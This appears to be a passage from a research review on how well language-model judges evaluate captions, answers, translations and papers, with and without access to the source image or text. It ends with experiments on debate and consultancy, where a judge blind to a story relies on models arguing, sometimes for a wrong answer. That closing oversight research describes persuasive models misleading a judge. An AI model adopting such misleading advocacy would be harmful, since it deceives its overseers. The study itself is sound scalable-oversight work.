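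More informative answers are usually longer, so the judges might have favoured length. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer in each pair through repetition and wordiness, without adding information, and kept the pairs whose lengths ended up within five words of each other. GPT-4o's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7. Across four judges and both benchmarks, between 26.0 and 45.5 points of bias remained, so length explains at most part of it. The padding may have inflated the remaining bias, because the better answer in the correctness-driven pairs is often the shorter one, which was padded, and a judge could reasonably mark it down for repetition.

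### Other explanations for a small score

A judge can use the images and still have a low image reliance score. On a benchmark where the wording always reveals the better answer, even a judge that examined every image would score zero. The benchmark by Chen and colleagues partly has this problem. A rule that always picks the more informative answer, without seeing any images, would be right on about 68% of the pairs, more than any judge in the table.

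But this cannot be the whole explanation. The rule fails on the other 32% of pairs, so a judge that used the image well could have gained up to 32 points there. GPT-4o had the image and still got about three quarters of these pairs wrong.

Mistakes in the human labels could also produce an apparent bias. Suppose that the less informative answer is really better in 25 of 100 pairs, and that people mislabel 10% of all pairs at random. On average, 7.5 pairs then wrongly enter the correctness-driven subset and 2.5 leave it, so a quarter of that subset (7.5 of 30) has the wrong label. A perfect judge would score 75% there and 96% on the other subset, an apparent bias of 21 points, which is still much less than the 59 points measured. Zou and colleagues also reviewed the labels by hand and corrected the errors they found, which should have reduced this effect.

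The image reliance score also measures only the net effect of the images. If images correct 11 of a judge's 100 verdicts and spoil 9 others, they change 20 verdicts, but the score is only 2. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) therefore counts every change. It tests thirteen judges on the same items with text only, with a matching image and with a misleading image, and records how often the label differs. According to its subtitle, irrelevant context destabilises such judges without informing them, so an image can change their verdicts without improving them.

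A judge may also look at the image and misread it. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) makes this point about a related test that edits the image and checks whether the verdict changes. An edit can change the verdict only if it changes how the judge reads the relevant part of the image. A judge that cannot make out the bars in the museum chart will give the same verdict after someone redraws them, however much it relies on what it sees.

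Two further results suggest that the judges in the table made some use of the images. Their image reliance scores were higher on the correctness-driven pairs than on the others, and their informativeness bias grew by up to 18.6 points when the researchers removed the images. Part of the remaining bias may come from the judges' instructions, which list accuracy as only one of five criteria. The human annotators had the same criteria but evidently gave accuracy more weight.

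The judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier. *MJ1* (2026) reports accuracies of 70% to 76% for the newer Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a later benchmark for judges. Both models had access to the images, so these scores do not show how much the images contributed.

### BIRCH

Zou and colleagues' remedy, which they call BIRCH, makes the judge correct both answers before it compares them:

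1. The judge checks each answer against the image, corrects what conflicts with it and removes unsupported claims, with a comment on what it removed and why.
2. It merges the two corrected answers into one text, the anchor.
3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one.

In the paper's illustration, one answer identifies an aircraft as a Boeing 747. The judge changes this to "a commercial airliner" and notes that the exact model cannot be confirmed. This makes the original claim stand out as unsupported in the third step.

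The anchor is a stand-in that the judge writes for itself. Unlike an ordinary caption, it covers every detail in the two answers, so the judge is less likely to treat an accurate detail as an invention just because the reference omits it. Zou and colleagues tested two simpler methods without this coverage. When GPT-4o first wrote a caption of the image, its accuracy on the benchmark by Chen and colleagues fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.8%. In the park example, the caption left out whether a name was visible, so the judge still accepted the invented one. When GPT-4o instead answered the question itself and used its answer as the reference, it did better on correctness-driven pairs (31.8%, up from 26.3%) but worse on the others, and its overall accuracy fell to 65.1%.

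With BIRCH, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 75.8%. Gains across eight judges and both benchmarks ranged from about 2.6 to 9.8 points, and the stronger models gained most. Judging took about twice as long. *MJ1* reports smaller gains from a structured prompt for checking claims against images, with 3.8 points on judging edited images and 1.7 on visual reasoning.

The improvement suggests that the plain judge was not fully using its ability to read the image. But the correction step also has the judge look for mistakes and remove speculation, some of which it could do from the text alone. For example, a judge might doubt a park bench inscription that happens to answer the question, even without seeing the photograph. Running BIRCH without the images, which Zou and colleagues did not do, would separate the two effects.

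Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o was right on only 45.3% of the correctness-driven pairs, still below chance. In one failure, involving a bar chart of social media accounts, the correct number of likes was 5,200 million, but the more detailed answer gave 5.2 million. GPT-4o copied the wrong number into its anchor and then chose the wrong answer because it matched the anchor.

### Checking captions one sentence at a time

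Critics can also judge accuracy separately from depth and detail. *Unblocking Fine-Grained Evaluation of Detailed Captions* (Gordon, Bitton and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this, DOCCI-Critique. Fourteen models each described 100 photographs, writing one paragraph per photograph, which produced 10,216 sentences. Five people checked each sentence against the photograph and explained any error they found. A sentence counted as accurate if most of them judged it accurate.

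The researchers also trained a critic, VNLI-Critique, on separate captions with the same kind of human labels. It receives the image, a sentence and the preceding text, and decides whether the sentence is accurate. In a separate step, it explains what is wrong. The table compares it with models without this training. The first two columns give the macro-F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for accurate and inaccurate sentences, so a critic cannot score well by accepting every sentence. The chart captions come from the collection by Huang and colleagues. For the last column, the researchers told each model that a sentence about a photograph was wrong and asked it to explain why, and people checked the explanation.

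| Critic, with the image | Photographs, macro-F1 | Charts, macro-F1 | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNLI-Critique | 0.83 | 0.68 | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.70 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.74 | 0.79 | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.36 | 0.74 | 45.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.58 | 0.44 | 36.0% |

Training clearly helped VNLI-Critique with photographs, but it did worse than three general-purpose models on charts, which its training did not cover. Gordon and colleagues call its chart results highly competitive, which overstates them. Someone choosing a critic for the museum paragraph would learn little from VNLI-Critique's score on photographs.

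In this literature, the explanations come closest to written feedback on a description. Even when given the photograph and told that the sentence was wrong, the best critic failed to identify the error about a quarter of the time. In ordinary use, it would first have to find the faulty sentence.

In a further experiment, VNLI-Critique flagged caption sentences in two large collections, and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote them using the critiques. People judged that 15% of the flagged sentences in one collection and 24% in the other were accurate before the rewriting. Rewriting raised these shares to 61% and 75%.

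### Ranking and scoring

VNLI-Critique was far better at ranking the fourteen captioning models than at judging single sentences. Its ranking by each model's share of fully accurate paragraphs had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking. Over many captions, a critic's mistakes largely cancel out if they do not favour particular models.

In *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast when judges chose between detailed captions. Annotators compared more than 6,000 pairs of captions, written by fourteen models and by people, for accuracy and coverage of the image. They were told to penalise invented objects heavily and to ignore length. The table shows how often a judge made the same choice as the annotators, with ties as a third option, and how closely the judge's ranking of the models matched the human ranking. The easiest pairs come from models of very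 different quality and the hardest from models of similar quality.

| Judge | All pairs | Easiest pairs | Hardest pairs | Ranking of models (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | 68.3% | 81.0% | 62.0% | – |
| GPT-4o with the image | 62.8% | 74.0% | 55.7% | 0.93 |
| Always the longer caption | 58.5% | 67.2% | 52.1% | 0.71 |

On single pairs, GPT-4o with the image was only 4.3 points better than a rule that judges captions by length alone. The length rule does well partly because longer captions often cover more of the image, and coverage was one of the criteria. GPT-4o was much better at ranking the models, because the length rule consistently favours wordy models and this error does not cancel out. Also giving GPT-4o a human-written caption made almost no difference on single pairs (62.7%) and slightly improved the ranking, to 0.94.

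Absolute scores are less reliable still. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges' scores with human scores from 1 to 5 on 5,717 answers from the benchmark by Chen and colleagues. The judges matched the human score exactly on only 32% to 34% of answers and were off by two or more points on 24% to 30%. They were especially lenient with bad answers. Answers that people scored 1 averaged 1.9 from Gemini 2.5 Flash and almost 3 from Phi-4-reasoning-vision. All three judges also scored the best answers too low.

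Some of this squeezing towards the middle would occur even with a perfect judge, because only one person scored each answer and a few of the answers marked worst will have deserved better.

Kumar and colleagues also calculated how wide a range around the judge's score has to be to include the human score 90% of the time. They set the width with one half of the answers and checked it on the other. LLaVA-Critic, an open model trained for judging, had a correlation of 0.51 with human scores on charts, its highest among 14 types of task, but the range there still averaged 3.1 points on a scale only 4 points wide. Such a judge has some ability to tell a better answer about a chart from a worse one, but a score of 4 from it is almost no evidence of how good the answer is.

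On Polaris, a collection of captions with scores averaged over several people, LLaVA-Critic had a correlation of 0.91 and a range of just 0.7 points. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the clearer task and better human scores. The choice of judge also matters. Phi-4-reasoning-vision, which is twice as large as LLaVA-Critic, had a correlation of only 0.13 on the same captions.

### Planted errors and newer judges

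Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tested more recent models. They took 600 questions and instructions about images and had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a good answer to each. Gemini then produced altered versions, each with one kind of error, such as a labrador in place of a dalmatian or an increase of 12% in place of 15%. Human reviewers checked every change and set aside those that did not deserve a lower score, such as paraphrases, to serve as a comparison.

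Four judges with access to the image scored the original and altered answers separately. Khan and colleagues counted an error as missed if the score stayed the same. With a plain prompt, the judges missed between 32% and 44% of the errors. But the scores also changed after most of the harmless edits, as this table shows.

| Judge | Score changed after an error | Score changed after a harmless edit |
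|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.7% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.4% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 59.4% | 50.0% |

If a judge's score changes after 57% of harmless edits and 58% of errors, a change is hardly evidence that it noticed the error. The same problem affects one of the paper's recommendations, having judges score several predefined aspects of an answer. For GPT-5.4, this reduced missed errors from 44.1% to 28.2%, but at least one relevant score then changed after 71.8% of errors and 71.6% of harmless edits. GPT-5.4 had become more sensitive to changes of any kind, but no better at telling errors from harmless edits.

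The judges did better when they saw the original and the altered answer side by side. With a plain prompt, they failed to choose the original in only 13% to 23% of pairs with an error. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend comparisons over single scores, consistent with the finding that judges rank better than they score. The harmless edits are again a reason for caution, because the judges preferred one version in 82% to 87% of those pairs even though both deserved the same verdict.

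As in the first version of the X-ray test by Cheng, Wen and Lu, a judge can detect some planted errors from the text alone, such as a bridge described as both open and closed. The detection rates therefore include both errors the judges caught by using the image and errors they caught from the text. When the judges scored answers one at a time, errors in directly visible details, such as objects, colours and positions, were among the hardest to detect.

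More reasoning did not reliably help. When the judges compared two answers, they generally did worse at the highest reasoning setting than at the low or medium one. Khan and colleagues also found that some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's written justifications mentioned an error although the score had not changed. Counting these as detections improved the results only slightly, so in most of the missed cases the judge had not mentioned the error.

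## Judging text with and without its source document

A judge that misses an error in a description of a photograph may have misread the photograph. Text sources avoid this problem because a language model can read them directly. Access to the source text usually helps, especially when the judge would otherwise rely on its own beliefs. But some weaker models judge worse when given more material, and even strong models make poor use of the passages they are given.

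Researchers have compared judges with and without the source in several text tasks. The source may be an encyclopedia for a factual claim, the foreign-language original for a translation, or the full paper for a research abstract. Exam-style questions have no source document, but a reference answer can do a similar job.

### Factual claims

The comparison is simplest for claims that an encyclopedia can settle. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had three systems write biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. The systems were InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both from OpenAI, and PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and looked for each fact in Wikipedia. A biography's score is

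f = (atomic facts that Wikipedia supports) / (all atomic facts in the biography)

and a system's FActScore is the average over its biographies, leaving out requests that it declined.

The researchers then tried replacing the annotators with a language model. In one condition, the model received an atomic fact and the question "True or False?", so it had to answer from memory. In another, it also received passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of facts that each checker accepted.

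| Checker | InstructGPT's biographies | ChatGPT's | PerplexityAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with Wikipedia | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT from memory | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| LLaMA 7B from memory | 49.6 | 50.5 | 36.8 |
| LLaMA 7B with passages | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |

Judging from memory, ChatGPT accepted about 90% of the facts in its own biographies, although people could confirm only 58%. Even if it accepted every supported fact, it must have accepted about three quarters of the unsupported ones. It gave the lowest score to PerplexityAI, whose biographies were the most accurate. When given the source passages, it ranked the three systems correctly and came within seven points of the human figure for each.

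Checking from memory is weak here because a model that has learned a false claim, such as that an actor won an award, may write it in a biography and then confirm it when asked. The biographies were also much less accurate for people who rarely appear in training data, and a checker trained on similar data probably has little information about the same people.

LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta, gave estimates for InstructGPT and ChatGPT that were closer to the human figures without the passages, but this is weak evidence that it judged facts better without them. Flipping a coin for each fact would have given about 50% for every system and come almost as close. The comparison also uses totals, in which wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out, so a total can be close to the human figure even when many individual verdicts are wrong. For PerplexityAI, LLaMA's estimate was 34.7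 points too low from memory and almost exact with passages, while coin flips would have been 21.5 points too low.

When LLaMA had the passages, it accepted too many claims. To correct this, Min and colleagues added a second check, which hides each word of a claim in turn and estimates how likely that word is. Requiring claims to pass both checks reduced the error to 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but raised it to 9.9 for PerplexityAI because the combined check was too strict.

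Wikipedia is also an incomplete source. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts and found that annotators had given about a quarter of them that label because Wikipedia didn't mention them. For example, neither the page on the actress Julia Faye nor the one on the 1934 film *Cleopatra* mentions the other, so the annotators marked the claim that she appeared in it as unsupported. In another 10%, the annotators were wrong, typically because the information was on a different page. A checker with the source still has to decide how to treat claims the source doesn't mention, as does a checker working from a written account of an image.

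*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, keeps the same two steps of splitting a text into facts and checking each one. It also keeps the original assumptions that support is never debatable, that all facts matter equally and that the source does not contradict itself. The second assumption would be a problem for the museum paragraph, which would score 90% if it contained ten atomic facts and only the science museum's figure was wrong. The missing July opening would not lower the score, because the method counts only facts that the text includes.

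A metric that checks every statement against passages can also penalise honest caution. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) is a small pilot study of questions that the supplied material only partly answers. It applied RAGAS, a widely used metric of this kind, to twenty responses. RAGAS found unsupported content in all twenty, including five that the study's author considered free of it. It treated advice, arithmetic on the supplied figures and statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported. By that standard, the museum critic's two most useful remarks, that the figures add up to 1,000,000 and that it cannot check the bars, would count as unsupported. The study notes that RAGAS measures whether a response stays within its context, as its designers intended. That makes it the wrong measure when a good response should point out what the context lacks.

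### Answers to questions

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, asked whether a language model can judge an answer to a question it could not answer itself. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a common test of chat models. Six models answered all 200 questions. Experts marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect, and the researchers dropped the 14% on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

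Five of the models then served as judges. In one of the two tasks, a judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and had to pick the correct one. It saw each pair in both orders, and a change of verdict counted as a tie. The judge had either no reference answer, one it had written itself, or one written by an expert.

The measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

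κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the observed rate of agreement with the experts and e is the rate expected by chance. If a judge agrees with the experts on 80% of items and chance would produce 50%, kappa is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6. The table separates questions the judge had answered correctly from those it had answered incorrectly.

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own reference | Expert's reference |
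|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed with the experts much less on questions that it had got wrong itself. Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, did no better than chance on them. With an expert's reference, GPT-4o's kappa on the questions it had got wrong rose from 0.30 to 0.83, so most of the difficulty came from not knowing the right answer rather than from the answers being harder to judge.

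The judge's own answer helped only when it was right. On questions GPT-4o got wrong, writing a reference first lowered its kappa from 0.30 to 0.16, apparently because it then judged the two answers against its own mistake. GPT-4o also became slightly less accurate on image questions when it used its own answer as the reference, which fits this pattern.

This result applies directly to critics that cannot see the source. General knowledge is often enough to answer a finance question, but a judge cannot use it to work out the height of a bar in the museum chart. A judge without the chart is therefore always in the position GPT-4o was in on the questions it got wrong, and an expert's reference answer helps by supplying the missing fact.

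The reference answer has to be correct. Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges expert answers that people had edited to make the final result wrong while keeping the style, and correct answers to unrelated questions. The next table combines all five judges' results on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

| Reference answer | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
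| Written by GPT-4o, confirmed as correct by people | 0.61 |
| For an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

A wrong reference did far more harm than an unrelated one, which had little effect. The judges apparently identified unrelated texts as useless, but plausible wrong answers led them to reject correct ones. Occasionally a judge detected that the reference was wrong and graded the answer correctly.

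Some prompts make it harder for a judge to reject a wrong reference. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) uses two sets of instructions for rating answers from 1 to 5. The set used without a reference asks for a rating of how truthful the answer is. The set used with a reference states that the reference is correct and asks how consistent the answer is with it, so a judge that overrules a mistaken reference violates its instructions.

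Reference answers can also be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 answers that MT-Bench supplied for the 40 maths and reasoning questions and found that 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. They recommend that people verify every reference, but people don't necessarily have to write it, since verified GPT-4o answers worked nearly as well as answers written by experts.

Human checking remains necessary because judges also favour their own work. They were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it, especially when they had no reference answer or had written the reference themselves. Statistical methods can correct such biases by comparing the judge's verdicts with a small set of human labels. However, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, these methods can at most halve the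 number of human labels a test would need without a judge.

### Translations

A translation has to match its source, as a caption has to match its image. People can judge a translation by comparing it with the source, which requires knowing both languages. They can also compare it with a human reference translation, which requires knowing only the language of the translation.

In *Lost in the Source Language*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had five models score translations from English into German, Chinese into English and English into Russian on a scale from 0 to 100. The models received the translation alone, with the source, with a reference translation or with both. The table shows the percentage of translation system pairs that the models' average scores put in the same order as human ratings did. Random guessing would get 50%.

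| Judge | Translation only | With source | With reference | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 73.7 | 80.7 | 88.7 | 84.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.5 | 59.1 | 70.1 | 65.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.0 | 59.9 | 78.8 | 74.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.6 | 64.6 | 79.6 | 77.0 |

The source alone helped GPT-3.5 and the largest Llama model but made the three smaller models worse. When a judge already had the reference, adding the source lowered the accuracy of all five models, though some of the drops were small, such as GPT-3.5's loss of 1.5 points.

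To summarise the effect of each text, the researchers calculated its Shapley value, which averages what the text adds over the possible orders of adding the two texts. For the source this is

½ · [ (with source − translation only) + (with both − with reference) ]

On this measure, GPT-3.5 gained ½ · (11.7 − 1.5), or 5.1 points, from the source, almost as much as the 6.6 points it gained from the reference. Llama 2 7B lost 3.0 points with the source and gained 15.9 with the reference. The paper's conclusion that models cannot fully use the source therefore fits the small models best. When GPT-3.5 compared translations of single sentences, however, the source helped it much less than the reference did. From English into German, its Kendall's tau with human ratings was 0.18 for the translation alone, 0.21 with the source, 0.28 with the reference and 0.26 with both.

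Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to weak cross-lingual ability. With a reference, the judge compares two texts in the same language and can detect that one has "July" where the other has "June". With the source, it has to work out what the original means before comparing the two. A model that does this badly adds its own mistakes to the verdict, so the extra text acts as noise. Images that GPT-4 read poorly similarly lowered its accuracy on eye cases.

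The judges did fairly well with the translation alone because fluent translations tend to be accurate. The researchers found support for this explanation in the probabilities the models assigned to the translations.

In another test, the models received the source and had to mark the serious error in each of 50 German translations, such as a wrong number, a wrong name or a missing negation. Llama 2 70B marked the whole error in 75% of them and GPT-3.5 in 55%. But most of the words they marked were not part of the error. Precision was 15% for Llama 2 70B and 19% for GPT-3.5. The test excluded omissions, which only the source or a reference can reveal.

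Training on human error annotations considerably improved Llama 2 7B's scoring of translations from Chinese, but the model still usually did best with the reference alone. This limitation may not apply to every kind of model. Huang and colleagues mention two older metrics that can do best with the source, reference and translation together. Both were built on another type of language model and trained specifically to evaluate translations.

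All five judges date from 2023, and the researchers left out GPT-4 for lack of resources, so the result is evidence about early and mostly small models. A current model that translates well between the two languages should be able to use the source much more easily, but translating well does not prove that it uses the source when judging. GPT-3.5 could also translate between these languages, yet it judged slightly better without the source when it had a reference.

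### Research papers

The information scientist Mike Thelwall has repeatedly found that ChatGPT scores the overall quality of research better from a summary than from the full text, even though people with an interest in the work's success write the summaries. *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (2024) summarises his earlier finding that ChatGPT's scores are more useful when it gets a paper's title and abstract than when it gets the title alone or the full text. The pattern also holds for impact case studies, in which British universities describe the benefits of their research to society. According to *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026), ChatGPT's scores for these correlated more strongly with expert scores when it had only titles and summaries.

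Some studies have found that models score papers no more accurately from the full text than from the abstract, possibly because the abstract contains the main claims and the details in the full text distract the model. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* found that full texts generally raise the scores. It suggests that models cannot assess complex methods and may take a long methods section as a sign of good work, whether or not the methods are sound.

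The scores probably agree with experts partly because of features that have little to do with an individual paper's quality. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* cites an analysis in which ChatGPT gave higher scores to articles that had longer abstracts, appeared in high-impact journals or came from certain countries. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) describes a study of more than 99,000 articles in which complex language in the abstract was more closely related to ChatGPT's scores than to expert scores in many fields. It also notes that a model given only the abstract can detect a claim of originality but cannot verify it.

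The expert scores in this research are also often indirect. The 2024 study used articles from the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of research at British universities, and took each department's average as the expert score for its articles. Two articles from the same department therefore had the same score even if one was excellent and the other badly flawed. The study also used only the 100 articles with the highest departmental averages and the 100 with the lowest in each field, and leaving out the middle tends to increase a correlation. Such data can show that ChatGPT distinguishes the work of strong departments from that of weak ones, but not that it has found the faults in a particular paper.

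Even with a direct expert score for every paper, a correlation would say little about a single case. If ChatGPT's scores have a correlation r with the experts' scores, the best linear prediction of an expert score leaves an error with a standard deviation of

√(1 − r²)

times the standard deviation of the expert scores themselves. With r = 0.5, the factor is 0.87, so knowing ChatGPT's score reduces the uncertainty about one paper by only 13%. If these errors are independent, averaging over 100 papers makes them ten times smaller. The same scores can thus be useful for comparing large groups of papers and nearly useless for deciding about one.

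A score also contains no criticism to check. Suppose an abstract reports that free entry raised museum visits by 30%. A reviewer with only the abstract might object that a popular exhibition could explain the rise, and that the study needed to compare these museums with others that kept charging. If the full paper makes that comparison, this plausible objection is wrong. A figure in the paper might also show that visits were already rising before the change, a serious problem that the reviewer cannot find. The reviewer could still give the paper the same score as an expert. To learn whether the review is sound, someone has to search the full paper, including its figures, for evidence that refutes each criticism.

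Full texts also help strong models more than the scoring studies suggest. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) tested models on questions whose answers come from systematic reviews, which combine evidence from many studies. The models received either the full articles or only their abstracts. Most of the weakest models did better with the abstracts, in one case by 24.8%, which the paper takes as a sign that they cannot handle long inputs. The best models usually did better with the full articles; DeepSeek R1, for example, gained 4.8%. The test covered question answering, but a critic also has to find the relevant passage in a long paper before it can raise or withdraw an objection.

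### Answers based on supplied passages

Many AI products answer questions from retrieved passages or summarise documents, and developers use language-model judges to compare versions of these products. The judge is given the source and must prefer output that the source supports over output that only sounds right. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench to test this, with 2,000 pairs of answers and the passages they should be based on.

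In one example, the passages describe the 2015 NBA draft, in which the Minnesota Timberwolves had the first pick. Both answers include this, but one adds that the Los Angeles Lakers would have the first pick in 2018. Nothing in the passages supports that addition, so the other answer is better.

The benchmark tells judges to apply four criteria in a fixed order:

1. If one answer declines because the passages lack the information, decide whether declining was right.
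2. If both give an answer, prefer the one that is more faithful to the passages.
3. If both are equally faithful, prefer the more complete one.
4. If both are equally complete, prefer the more concise one.

Each pair of answers differs mainly on one criterion. The judge sees each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and gets credit only if it picks the better answer both times, so random guessing scores 25%. The table shows the percentage of pairs each judge got right, for two general reasoning models and for SFRJudge-70B, a model trained for judging.

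| The better answer | Task | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | SFRJudge-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers; the other declines without reason | Questions | 96.0 | 92.0 | 87.6 |
| Declines; the other invents an answer | Questions | 48.4 | 52.0 | 32.4 |
| Is more faithful | Questions | 84.4 | 72.0 | 60.8 |
| Is more faithful | Summaries | 59.2 | 50.4 | 54.8 |
| Is more complete | Questions | 48.4 | 41.2 | 40.8 |
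| Is more complete | Summaries | 63.7 | 60.6 | 53.4 |
| Is more concise | Questions | 15.3 | 20.4 | 44.7 |
| Is more concise | Summaries | 27.0 | 26.2 | 36.1 |
| Average | | 55.3 | 51.9 | 51.4 |

OpenAI's o1 had the highest average of the 20 models tested. All of them are now at least a generation old, so the exact figures will not hold for current judges, and the differences between the rows are more informative.

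In the first two rows, o1 showed a strong preference for answers with content. When the passages contained the answer, it almost always rejected an unnecessary refusal. When they did not, it reliably chose the honest refusal over an invented answer in fewer than half of the pairs. A judge that always preferred the answer with content would score 100% and 0%, an average of 50%. o1 averaged 72%, so it made some use of the passages, but it still gave answers too much credit for having content. The judge in the park example from the image benchmark made the same mistake when it preferred an invented name to the correct reply that no name was visible. A developer who selects critics with such a judge could reward mirages over abstention.

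Both o1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored below chance on conciseness in question answering. The longer answers in these pairs averaged 281 tokens (words or parts of words) and the concise ones 116, so a preference for longer answers would explain the result. Telling the judges exactly which criterion to apply helped most with conciseness and justified refusals, but the overall improvement was small, so confusion about the order of the criteria can't be the main problem.

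Judges also reached correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations of six judges and decide whether each correct verdict rested on the intended criterion. Counting only the verdicts that passed this check lowered accuracy by about 20 points on average. Most of the drop came from completeness and conciseness, while judges usually gave the right reason when they chose the more faithful answer. GPT-4o is an imperfect checker, since it scored only 45.8% on the benchmark itself, but the result is further evidence that a correct verdict can rest on a poor critique.

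For six of the stronger judges, accuracy generally fell as the passages and answers grew longer, and longer answers lowered it more than longer passages did. A majority vote among three judges rarely did better than the best of the three, and a majority vote over ten responses from one judge hardly changed its results.

MiniCheck-7B, a small model trained to decide whether a text supports a statement, chose the more faithful summary in 70.4% of pairs, compared with 59.2% for o1. On questions, it nearly equalled o1, with 83.2%. The comparison somewhat favors MiniCheck because it scores each answer separately. The order of the answers cannot affect its choice, so guessing would give it about 50% instead of 25%. It scored only 20.4% on justified refusals, because checking whether passages support a statement does not show whether declining to answer was right.

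## Judges who depend on others to report a hidden text

The judges in ContextualJudgeBench could read the passages themselves. A judge that cannot read a text, for instance because it is too long or confidential, has to rely on others who have. Unlike the neutral describer who writes a stand-in, these readers may be trying to persuade the judge of a particular answer, which may be wrong.

Researchers have studied this arrangement mainly to learn how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They imitate this difference in knowledge by hiding a text from the judge. Most of the experiments use science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words from QuALITY, a collection of long texts with multiple-choice questions. The judge sees a question and two possible answers, one of them correct, but not the story. Because the events are invented, general knowledge doesn't help much,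 and a judge with no other information can do little more than guess.

### Debate and consultancy

In a debate, two models that have read the story argue for opposite answers. In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer the researchers assign, which is right half of the time. The judge can question this consultant but does not know whether the assigned answer is right.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) compared debate with consultancy, using OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and consultant. Each session had three rounds. The two debaters could each write up to 150 words per round and the consultant up to 300, so both kinds of transcript had a 900-word limit.

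In one of the paper's examples, a debater has to show that a story's narrator does not regard a man named Gorb, who claims to be an alien, as a hero. A round works as follows:

1. The debater drafts 16 arguments. One of them quotes the narrator's curt "Good-by, Mr. Gorb" as a sign of contempt.
2. A program searches the story for each quotation, ignoring capitals and punctuation. It marks the quotation as verified if the exact words appear and as unverified if they do not.
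3. Another model, which has not seen the story either, picks the draft that seems most likely to convince the judge.
4. The opponent does the same for the other answer, and both arguments go into the transcript.

The debaters write at the same time, so they cannot respond to each other until the second round. After the third round, the judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer. Its instructions are to trust only verified quotations.

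The program checks that the quoted words are in the story, but not whether they mean what the debater claims or what the next sentence adds. The experiment still depends on this check because, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater defending the wrong answer could otherwise invent a different story, and the judge could not find out.

### Results with a hidden story

The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

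| What the judge receives | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A consultant's arguments | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | 89% |

A debate transcript contains information from the story, so a judge that reads one can exceed the accuracy limit for blind critics. To measure how much of the missing information a method makes up for, Khan and colleagues use the ratio

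(accuracy with the method − accuracy without help) / (accuracy with the story − accuracy without help)

For the model judge, this is 28 / 44.5, or about 63%, for debate and 6 / 44.5, or about 13%, for consultancy. The human figures are less suitable for the calculation. The 89% comes from an earlier study with different readers, though Khan and colleagues expect people to do at least that well on their questions. The 60% comes from a separate set of 24 questions.

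Human judges' stated confidence also helped show which of their verdicts to trust. Judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of debate verdicts, and 94% of those were right. A judge who abstained on the rest would answer 65 of 100 questions and get about 61 right.

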